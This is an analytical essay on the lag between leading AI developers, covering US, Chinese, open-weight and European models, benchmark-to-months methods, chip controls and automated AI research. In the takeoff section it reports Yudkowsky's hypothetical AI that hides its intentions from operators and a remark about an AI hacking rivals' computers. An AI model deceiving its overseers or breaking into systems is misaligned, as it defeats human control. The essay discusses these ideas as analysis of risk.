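Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A small developer with a fixed budget keeps gaining access to older capabilities but falls further behind the newest ones.

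### How older industries compare

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned about their work. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he reported that rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and usually knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. They learned from suppliers, customers, patents, staff who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, and taking the product apart.

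Learning about a product takes less time than making one. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) found that imitators needed on average about 70% of the time and 65% of the money that the original innovator had spent. In the twelve months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had to do whatever learning it did from outside and also build a better model. The firms Mansfield studied typically took about that long just to find out what their rivals had done.

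In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry* (2001), Agarwal and Gort measured the time between a new product's first sale and the arrival of competitors. Across 46 important products, the average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They linked the fall partly to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms.

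If the interval had kept halving about every 24 years, it would have been roughly one year by 2020. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs offered a model of similar size 14 months later. The trend is weak evidence because it rests on only two averages, but on this measure language models seem to continue a long decline more than break with it. The very short lags came later, when several companies already had the staff, chips and data to build such models and only needed to learn the next step.

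### Stronger models that companies keep inside

Release dates may not show a company's real lead, because companies test models before selling them and may use the best ones privately for months. The time the follower took to match the leader's model equals the time between their releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Claude 3 Opus came out twelve months after GPT-4, but if Anthropic held it back for three months, the true lag was sixteen months. Publication dates can also overstate a lag. Gopher looked much further behind GPT-3 than it was because DeepMind kept it private for a year.

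For VP ≠ VNP, the correction could change which model came first. OpenAI's change log dates its proof to 6 November, seventeen days before publication. If Claude found its proof less than seventeen days before Anthropic posted it, OpenAI's model was first. Anthropic has not said how long Claude worked on the problem.

OpenAI's announcements in 2026 allow a rough estimate of how far the public lagged behind the company's internal models. At the start of August the company was using an internal version of Astra, "our next major model", to solve ten open problems (Willison, 2026). By early October mathematicians outside the company were using Astra to make sense of OpenAI's latest proofs, so they had waited at most about two months after that demonstration. But they were already behind again, because on 8 September OpenAI had credited its Navier–Stokes result to an unreleased model "significantly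 more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026).

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which introduced the October collection, credits "an internal frontier model" and links those words to the September announcement, so the same model may have produced the results in both. Aaronson heard in October that customers might get the model within a couple of months. Its release would then come about three months after the first public demonstration, and longer after OpenAI's staff began using it.

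Anthropic has also released some models to selected users first. In April 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview while the US government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no access, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The release date of such a model is ambiguous because some users have access before the public does.

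A hidden delay of two or three months would be large relative to a public lag of four months, but it widens the gap between companies only if one holds its models back longer than the other. The best evidence comes from the mathematical results, because they compare the companies' unreleased models. In the case of VP ≠ VNP, both companies' internal models had reached the same theorem by 23 November, so a large hidden lead in mathematics is unlikely for either. This evidence doesn't cover Google, and it is of little use for judging other skills, including AI research itself, where a private advantage might compound.

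Companies also have a strong financial reason not to keep a model private for long. Christiano, disagreeing with Kokotajlo, argued that a project that refused to sell its technology would fall behind those that sold theirs and reinvested the money. Anthropic is now spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and it needs paying customers to help cover that. Once a company releases a model, rivals can begin to test it, copy its behaviour and distil it.

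## The gap between American, Chinese and open-weight models

The leading American companies now match each other's models within weeks or months. Chinese companies take longer, and most estimates from 2026 put their best models three to nine months behind. Estimates are similar for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closed models are available only through their developers or the developers' partners.

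### Estimates in months and percentages

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was on average 7 months behind the best American one, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models were on average 4 months behind closed ones between January and May 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of 3 months. The Chinese gap and the open-weight gap are largely the same, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

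The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests individual models. CAISI (2026) judged in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December.

Estimates of the gap fell in July, when another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model beat every American model in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). The newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. A fellow of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3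 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* By late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

Other sources give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October.

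The AI Index's 2.7% figure uses scores from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The top scores there are near 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing that preference, so dividing one score by another doesn't give a meaningful capability ratio.

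*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that European companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's scores for the French company Mistral fit this range. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, a level OpenAI had passed eight months earlier with o1-mini. The estimate would be very different if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, counted as European.

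### How scores become months

To estimate a lag, researchers first combine results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. CAISI gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model therefore has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten, as in chess ratings.

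GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 14, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a certain kind of problem half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. The next step is to find when the leader passed the follower's present score. These are Epoch AI's scores for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and some earlier American models.

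| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6, was the first American model to score above 151.6, so the lag on 20 April was five months.

Epoch AI's main method gives the follower a shorter lag. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the follower scores higher than an earlier leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. If Kimi K2.6 passes this test against every American model released before Claude Opus 4.6, its lag falls to two and a half months. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models is four months by this rule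 and six months if the follower's score has to be strictly higher.

Another method estimates the lag by dividing the gap in scores by the rate at which the best score rises. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which is just over five months of progress at that rate.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 on its own would have been more than six months behind by the end of May. Estimates tend to be low just after a major Chinese release and high just before one.

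### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own results show V4 performing as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI tested the same model and estimated that it was eight months behind. The estimates differ mainly because they used different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on.

Many public tests are now too easy to show the differences between the best models. If DeepSeek V4 solves 97% of a set of problems, a model with 14 times the odds of success solves 99.8%, so a large difference in capability appears as a gap of about three percentage points. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

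Developers also train towards the tests they expect people to look at. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, so its own figures may understate the gap. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks that it had selected. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat Claude Fable 5, the newest American model, on only 12.

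A general score can hide a weakness in one field. Kimi K3 is behind the best American models at cyberattacks, and this gap matters more than a coding ranking to a government worried about such attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average and Kimi K3 never did.

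Chinese models can lead American ones when cost is taken into account. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as DeepSeek V4 and no more expensive, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 to DeepSeek V4's 800, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. American models lead by eight months for customers who want the best result regardless of price, but may have no lead for customers with small budgets.

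None of these estimates include unreleased models. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap between public models at under two months. Another argued that the gap was about six months if it included Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February 2026. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they seem to release models sooner after training than American companies do.

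### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2023

The figures so far measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Past scores also show how long the follower took to match a given American model. The table uses Epoch AI's scores, with a figure for Kimi K3 from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP. Epoch AI revises old scores when it adds new results, so differences of less than a point mean little.

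| American model | Released | Score | First Chinese model above it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | A model from May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 (145.3) | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148.2) | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 (151.6) | 8 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.7 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (about 158) | 4 months |

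DeepSeek R1 quickly matched o1 in competition mathematics, but it was still more than three points behind on this broader index. The time taken to catch up halved between GPT-4 and o1, then hardly changed until Kimi K3. The figure for Kimi K3 is the least certain, because its score is preliminary and only a fraction of a point above GPT-5.4 Pro's.

The gap in scores, by contrast, shrank, grew and then shrank again. SCSP estimated from Epoch AI's chart that it was 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In the summer of 2026 it was five points, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

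The gap can grow in points while staying the same in months, because the leaders have sped up. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in late 2024, compared with 14 since. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the old rate and about 8 at the new one. Chinese companies therefore had to improve much faster just to remain seven months behind.

The gap clearly narrowed between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has fluctuated without an obvious trend, and Kimi K3 is weak evidence of a lasting change. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi notes that its preliminary score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He also thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

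### Computing power and American chip controls

American companies train their models with far more computing power than Chinese companies do. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, though it calls this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher six and a half months later with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/86 as many. These totals cover the main training run but leave out failed experiments and, where a company used distillation, the computing used to train the model it copied.

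A follower that waits needs much less computing power, but a company that wants to be the first to find new methods needs chips for thousands of experiments. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader caught up in less than half the time it would otherwise have needed.

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Nvidia responded to the first version with the H800, a chip just within the limits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had already bought. Such controls take years to have their full effect because they limit only new purchases.

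DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that China was only a few months behind despite these controls, which suggests that they have not worked. Supporters of the controls can answer that China might otherwise have caught up completely. Bloomberg Intelligence noted that Chinese companies had turned to leaner methods while American ones relied on plentiful chips. The shortage of chips may have encouraged that efficiency, but nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with more. The controls probably help preserve the gap, but estimates of the lag in months are too noisy to show how much.

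### Open publication and China's draft export controls

Open publication helps Chinese companies keep up with one another, because when one releases a strong model, the others can study it, run it and build on it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one Chinese company stumbles, several others can take its place.

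Like the leader in Kokotajlo's model, American companies can read the same publications while keeping their own methods secret. This helps them stay ahead, though a fixed set of secrets keeps them ahead for less time as the whole field speeds up.

China may restrict what its companies share. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules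 and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The effect depends on how readily the ministry grants licences for new models. If it approves them quickly, little will change, but if it holds back the best ones, open-weight models will fall further behind even if Chinese research continues at the same speed. The open-weight gap would then be larger than the Chinese gap, and foreign researchers would find the Chinese gap harder to measure.

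### The number of copies and their use

A country's models can be as good as its rival's even if it can run far fewer copies of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their worldwide sample in March 2025 and China about 15%. If each copy of a model needs the same computing power, the United States could run five times as many copies as China. Benchmarks don't measure this difference, but it could matter a great deal for research, cyber defence and other work that many copies can share. Europe has even less, about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure by Negele and colleagues' estimate.

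Open-weight models can run outside the country that developed them. CAISI, for example, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own cloud servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models. The committee concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at that price and performance. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that cheaper open models could be weakening the American strategy of relying on having the best models.

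The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power comes mainly from this kind of spread. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he finds that America's success with machine tools fits a wider pattern. The countries that rose furthest trained enough ordinary engineers to use technologies with applications in many industries across the whole economy, often without having invented them. In an earlier article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), Ding argued that China is much better at producing innovations than at adopting them widely, and that people who look only at its best laboratories overestimate its power. He saw the same weakness in the post-war Soviet Union.

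On this view, a seven-month lag in the best model matters little if companies take ten years to reorganise their work around AI. Cheap open-weight models might help China with its weakness in adoption, but they help American firms and everyone else in the same way. Ding's argument is weaker for a technology that speeds up its own development. Machine tools took decades to spread and were not used to design their successors, so a country that was a few months ahead in building them had little chance to extend its lead.

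## Whether AI that does AI research widens leads

AI already helps with AI research by writing code, running experiments and checking results. Better AI can do more of this work, which brings the next improvement sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, a company three months ahead might widen its lead, even though companies have so far matched each other's models within months.

The feedback can also involve better chips and more factories, but these take years to build. In the quickest version, a company keeps the computers it has and improves only the software. Writers on AI call runaway progress of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

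### The returns parameter

Software counts as twice as good here if it lets the same chips do twice as much AI research. The returns parameter, r, is how many times the software's quality doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, the total effort has to quadruple to make the software twice as good.

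Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let S be the level of the software and E the cumulative research effort, both starting at 1, so that S = E^r. To double S, a project has to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI researchers are twice as productive as they were one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

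With r = 2, each doubling requires 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but the researchers are twice as productive, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6. With r = 1, the required effort and productivity both double, so every doubling takes 12 months. With r = 0.5, the required effort quadruples while productivity only doubles, so the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

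These cases fit into Ord's family of equations, because the speed of improvement is proportional to S raised to the power 2 − 1/r. When r is above 1, that power is also above 1, and each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. With r = 0.5, the power is zero, and the software improves by the same amount each year.

### What happens to a three-month lead

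Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart and neither learns from the other. The table shows the leader's capability divided by the follower's when the leader has completed one, two and five doublings.

| r | First three doublings (months) | After one doubling | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
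| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

The leader stays three months ahead of the follower in every row. With r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, so the leader is one doubling ahead when it finishes that doubling. After ten doublings, it is about 11 times as capable as the follower.

The table leaves out any sudden change of speed when AI takes over the research. Suppose software doubles every eight months with human researchers, and full automation at first makes progress eight times as fast, so the next doubling takes one month. Suppose also that the leader automates three months before the follower. When the follower automates, the leader is 4 times as capable as the follower if r is 0.5, 8 times if r is 1, and 68 times if r is 2.

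With r = 0.5, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.2 a year after the follower automates. With r = 1, it stays at 8. A head start could still be harmful when r is low, because the leader might do something irreversible while its advantage is near its peak.

### How large r might be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimate r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers estimate r by dividing the rate at which software has doubled by the rate at which cumulative research effort has doubled. For example, if software doubles 1.5 times a year while cumulative effort doubles 1.25 times a year, r is 1.2.

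At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, a leader three months ahead is 1.2 times as capable as the follower after one doubling, 1.33 times after five, and twice as capable only after thirteen. The range includes both rapid runaway growth and a steep slowdown. The first three doublings take 12, 7.3 and 4.4 months at the top of the range, and 12, 34 and 96 months at the bottom.

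Davidson and Houlden also estimated that full automation would initially speed up software progress about eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. This initial speedup may matter more than r for a short lead. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. A three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the old pace if progress were three times as fast, and two and a half years if it were ten times as fast.

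*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that claims about such an explosion rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and calls for targeted experiments. AI companies acquired more chips while they were hiring more researchers, so estimates may attribute progress to the researchers that came from the chips. A reader of the post would rather study the real tasks that AI would have to take over and what prevents it from doing them. The reader suggests looking at how much data AI needs, how well it handles unfamiliar problems and whether it can keep learning on the job.

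The formula for r also assumes that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research, which may be false if the AI has to wait for experiments. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results. AI that thinks a hundred times as fast but has the same chips for experiments would make research less than twice as fast. Better software can let the same chips run more experiments. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and testing them on the largest model still takes a large share of a company's chips.

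Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to measure how readily research labour can replace computing power. It could do so readily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in a second version that allowed for the growing size of experiments on the best AI systems. If the second version is right, a company's advantage would depend more on how many chips it has than on being a few months ahead in software.

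Problems may also get harder faster than they did in the past. A constant r already allows each doubling to need more effort, but r could also fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. If r began at 2 and dropped to 0.5 after five doublings, the leader would reach twice the follower's capability, and then its advantage would shrink. Training time also limits the advantage, because if no new model takes less than three months to train, a three-month lead can never amount to more than one generation of models.

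### Yudkowsky's fifty-minute year

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which the researchers are themselves software. He imagined several countries racing to make emulations, which are working copies of human brains on computers, after nanotechnology has made computers enormously powerful. One country succeeds a day before the others, whose emulations still suffer seizures and memory faults. The successful emulations think 10,000 times as fast as people, so they can do 27 years of work in that day.

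The emulations might spend the first hour learning to run at 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour they would experience about eleven years, and might reach a million times human speed. The advantage from a smaller discovery could also grow this way. Suppose one country makes its emulations 50% faster, fifty minutes before its rivals find the same method. If its emulations find two more 50% improvements in that time, they will be running at 3.4 times their original speed when the rivals make their first improvement.

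The example depends on powerful computers arriving before working emulations. If the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would give them only about 14 minutes of thinking, and Yudkowsky expected no special advantage from that. He used the example to show how unstable a race could become, and did not expect any of this to happen.

Language models share one feature of the unstable case, in that they work quickly and companies can run thousands of copies, as OpenAI did when it ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. But Yudkowsky also expected AI projects to have so little in common that they could hardly use each other's improvements, and that has not held up well. Today's companies build similar models, read the same papers and train on one another's outputs, so a rival has many ways to learn from the leader.

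If intelligence has an upper limit, the AIs that are behind eventually reach it too. But one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that even a fairly weak AI could use a thirty-minute head start to break into its rivals' computers.

### Whether slightly worse AI would come first

In their 2021 debate on takeoff speeds, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what AI would be doing just before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano suggested measuring AIs by how long they would need to improve themselves drastically without human help. He expected this time to fall fairly smoothly, perhaps by half each year. If so, an AI that could do it in a month would exist years before one that could do it in a day, and would have set off the transition before the faster one arrived.

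On this view, AI takes over AI research when it is about as fast as the human researchers, not thousands of times faster. Christiano expected AI to need about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact at this crossover. He gave the example of AI's output doubling every year under human researchers, then in six months and then three once AI took over. With fixed hardware, no finite r would make each doubling take half as long as the last, but Christiano expected AI to speed up work on hardware too.

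He also argued that economic competition would probably lead someone to build a weaker system before anyone built an AI capable of taking over the world. If a company could raise enough money to train the stronger system, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for six months.

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would exist but doubted that they would have nearly as much effect as stronger ones. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He also argued that no earlier cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had attracted 10% as many transactions.

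An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly even if its abilities rose smoothly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would behave well, because acting on its own plans would get it caught. A slightly more capable version, perhaps only two hours later, could hide everything and would no longer have that reason to behave well.

He thought Christiano's economic argument assumed too much foresight among investors. Companies might spend trillions on AI but neglect the method that mattered most, and one project could then spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano replied that such openings become rare once an industry is large, because so many people are already looking for them.

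Christiano did think a very fast takeoff was likely in one case. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started, they would begin with a system far more capable than the crossover required.

### Testing the two arguments on their examples

Both men discussed DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. By Christiano's figures, the strongest was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. He first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competition, and after working through the ratings he settled on about ten years ahead of the trend.

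He attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field of small teams and individual programmers. This fits his rule that jumps happen where few people are investing, but he had at first underestimated the jump. His explanation also allows for Yudkowsky's neglected method, since a crowded field can contain an approach that hardly anyone is pursuing.

The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to judge. Christiano pointed out that evolution did not select animals for their ability to build an industry, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can. He argued that companies should therefore find general abilities earlier, in a weaker form. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that a modest change to a brain can open up many new skills at once. Both points could be true, and neither indicates how far apart two companies would be when they made such a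 change.

AlphaFold 2 partly supports each of them. Yudkowsky noted that it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the first AlphaFold was not, so usefulness jumped from one version to the next. But an academic laboratory came close to matching it within seven months, so the jump did not give DeepMind a lasting lead.

AI coding tools are the best test so far of Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views, and the case they argued about most directly. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that wrote computer programs. Christiano thought it was not yet useful, and predicted a series of slightly better coding assistants that would greatly speed up programming before any final transition. Yudkowsky said he would have no grounds to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved dramatically in two years and programmers everywhere adopted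 it.

Coding assistants have since improved over many releases from several competing companies, much as Christiano expected. Investment has also grown, as his argument requires. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic alone now spends almost that much on computing every quarter, though part of that is for serving customers. These developments favour Christiano's account of the approach to powerful AI. They provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's central claim, which concerns what happens after AI can improve itself without people, a threshold he compared to the one in a nuclear reactor.

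### The leader's margin in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, combines gradual automation with an increasingly dangerous race. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help develop the next. Early in the story, AI speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%, and by September 2027 that progress is about fifty times as fast as it would be without AI.

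In the AI 2027 scenario, a Chinese project stays close to OpenBrain because China's government steals one of OpenBrain's models and gathers the country's chips under one developer. By October the project is about two months behind. Progress is then fifty times faster than normal, so a two-month gap equals more than eight years of progress at the normal pace.

The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going because its managers and the government fear that stopping would give away the lead. In the other, it slows down to make its AI safer, and the government moves most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain gives up part of its lead in time but gains a larger lead in computing power.

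The scenario assumes the theft and the two-month gap, so it is not evidence that events will go this way. But it does show that a lead can be equal to years of research at the ordinary pace and still be too short for careful safety work, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour may take weeks or months however fast research moves.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 mathematical model separates writing code from research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Its forecast for full automation of coding is about three years later than the group's previous model's, largely because it is based on a smaller speedup from partly automated research. The model covers only the leading developer, so users have to supply the leader's margin over rivals themselves. If the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms every human researcher takes a year, a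 rival three months behind will be three quarters of the way through it when the leader finishes, but if the step takes two months, the rival will not have started it.

### How much research AI does now

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

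OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

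These figures don't translate directly into faster progress. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the agents may be getting the easier ones. Three days of agents' work may also include many failed attempts. If agents took over half of all research work and did it instantly, the company's research would only be twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Agents would have to take over 90% of the work to make it ten times as fast.

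Small improvements could still have a sudden effect on long projects. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row and fails if any one of them fails. An agent working alone would complete the project about once in 1,600 attempts at March's success rate, about once in 49 at October's, and more than half the time at a 90% rate. This is the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected. In practice, researchers can correct a failed step and let the agent continue, so agents become useful well before they can work alone, as Christiano expected.

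Comparable figures from other organisations are older. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports a survey in which staff estimated that they used the company's AI in about 60% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to it.

People can misjudge such gains. In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a group that tests AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Much better tools have since replaced the ones they used, so the result doesn't show how AI affects programmers' speed today. It is still a good reason to prefer OpenAI's measurements of completed tasks to researchers' impressions.

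In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI has effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

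The argument that organisations are slow to adopt new tools seems stronger for hospitals or schools than for an AI company, which can give its own researchers new tools on the day it finishes them. The gap between testable and open-ended tasks matters more for whether AI speeds up AI research. An agent can test whether a program runs, but deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing is open-ended, and people would remain a bottleneck if AI stayed poor at such decisions. OpenAI's results fit this division only loosely, since engineers can also test inference code, yet agents still failed at most of that work.

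### Whether rivals automate at the same time

The effect on a lead depends on what lets each company speed up. Suppose a follower is three months behind, and automation makes research ten times as fast. If each company automates when its own AI reaches the necessary level, the follower automates three months after the leader and stays three months behind. But the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows, because the leader now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in two and a half years.

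If both companies automate their research on the same day, perhaps because a third company sells them the same AI, the follower can do its remaining three months of ordinary work in about nine days. Kokotajlo withdrew his argument about hoarded ideas because of this same shortening.

The leading American companies will probably automate AI research at nearly the same time, because their models have stayed close in capability. Followers elsewhere can download open-weight models only a few months behind. But a leader can keep its best research agents for itself. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published results on a common set of AI research tasks.

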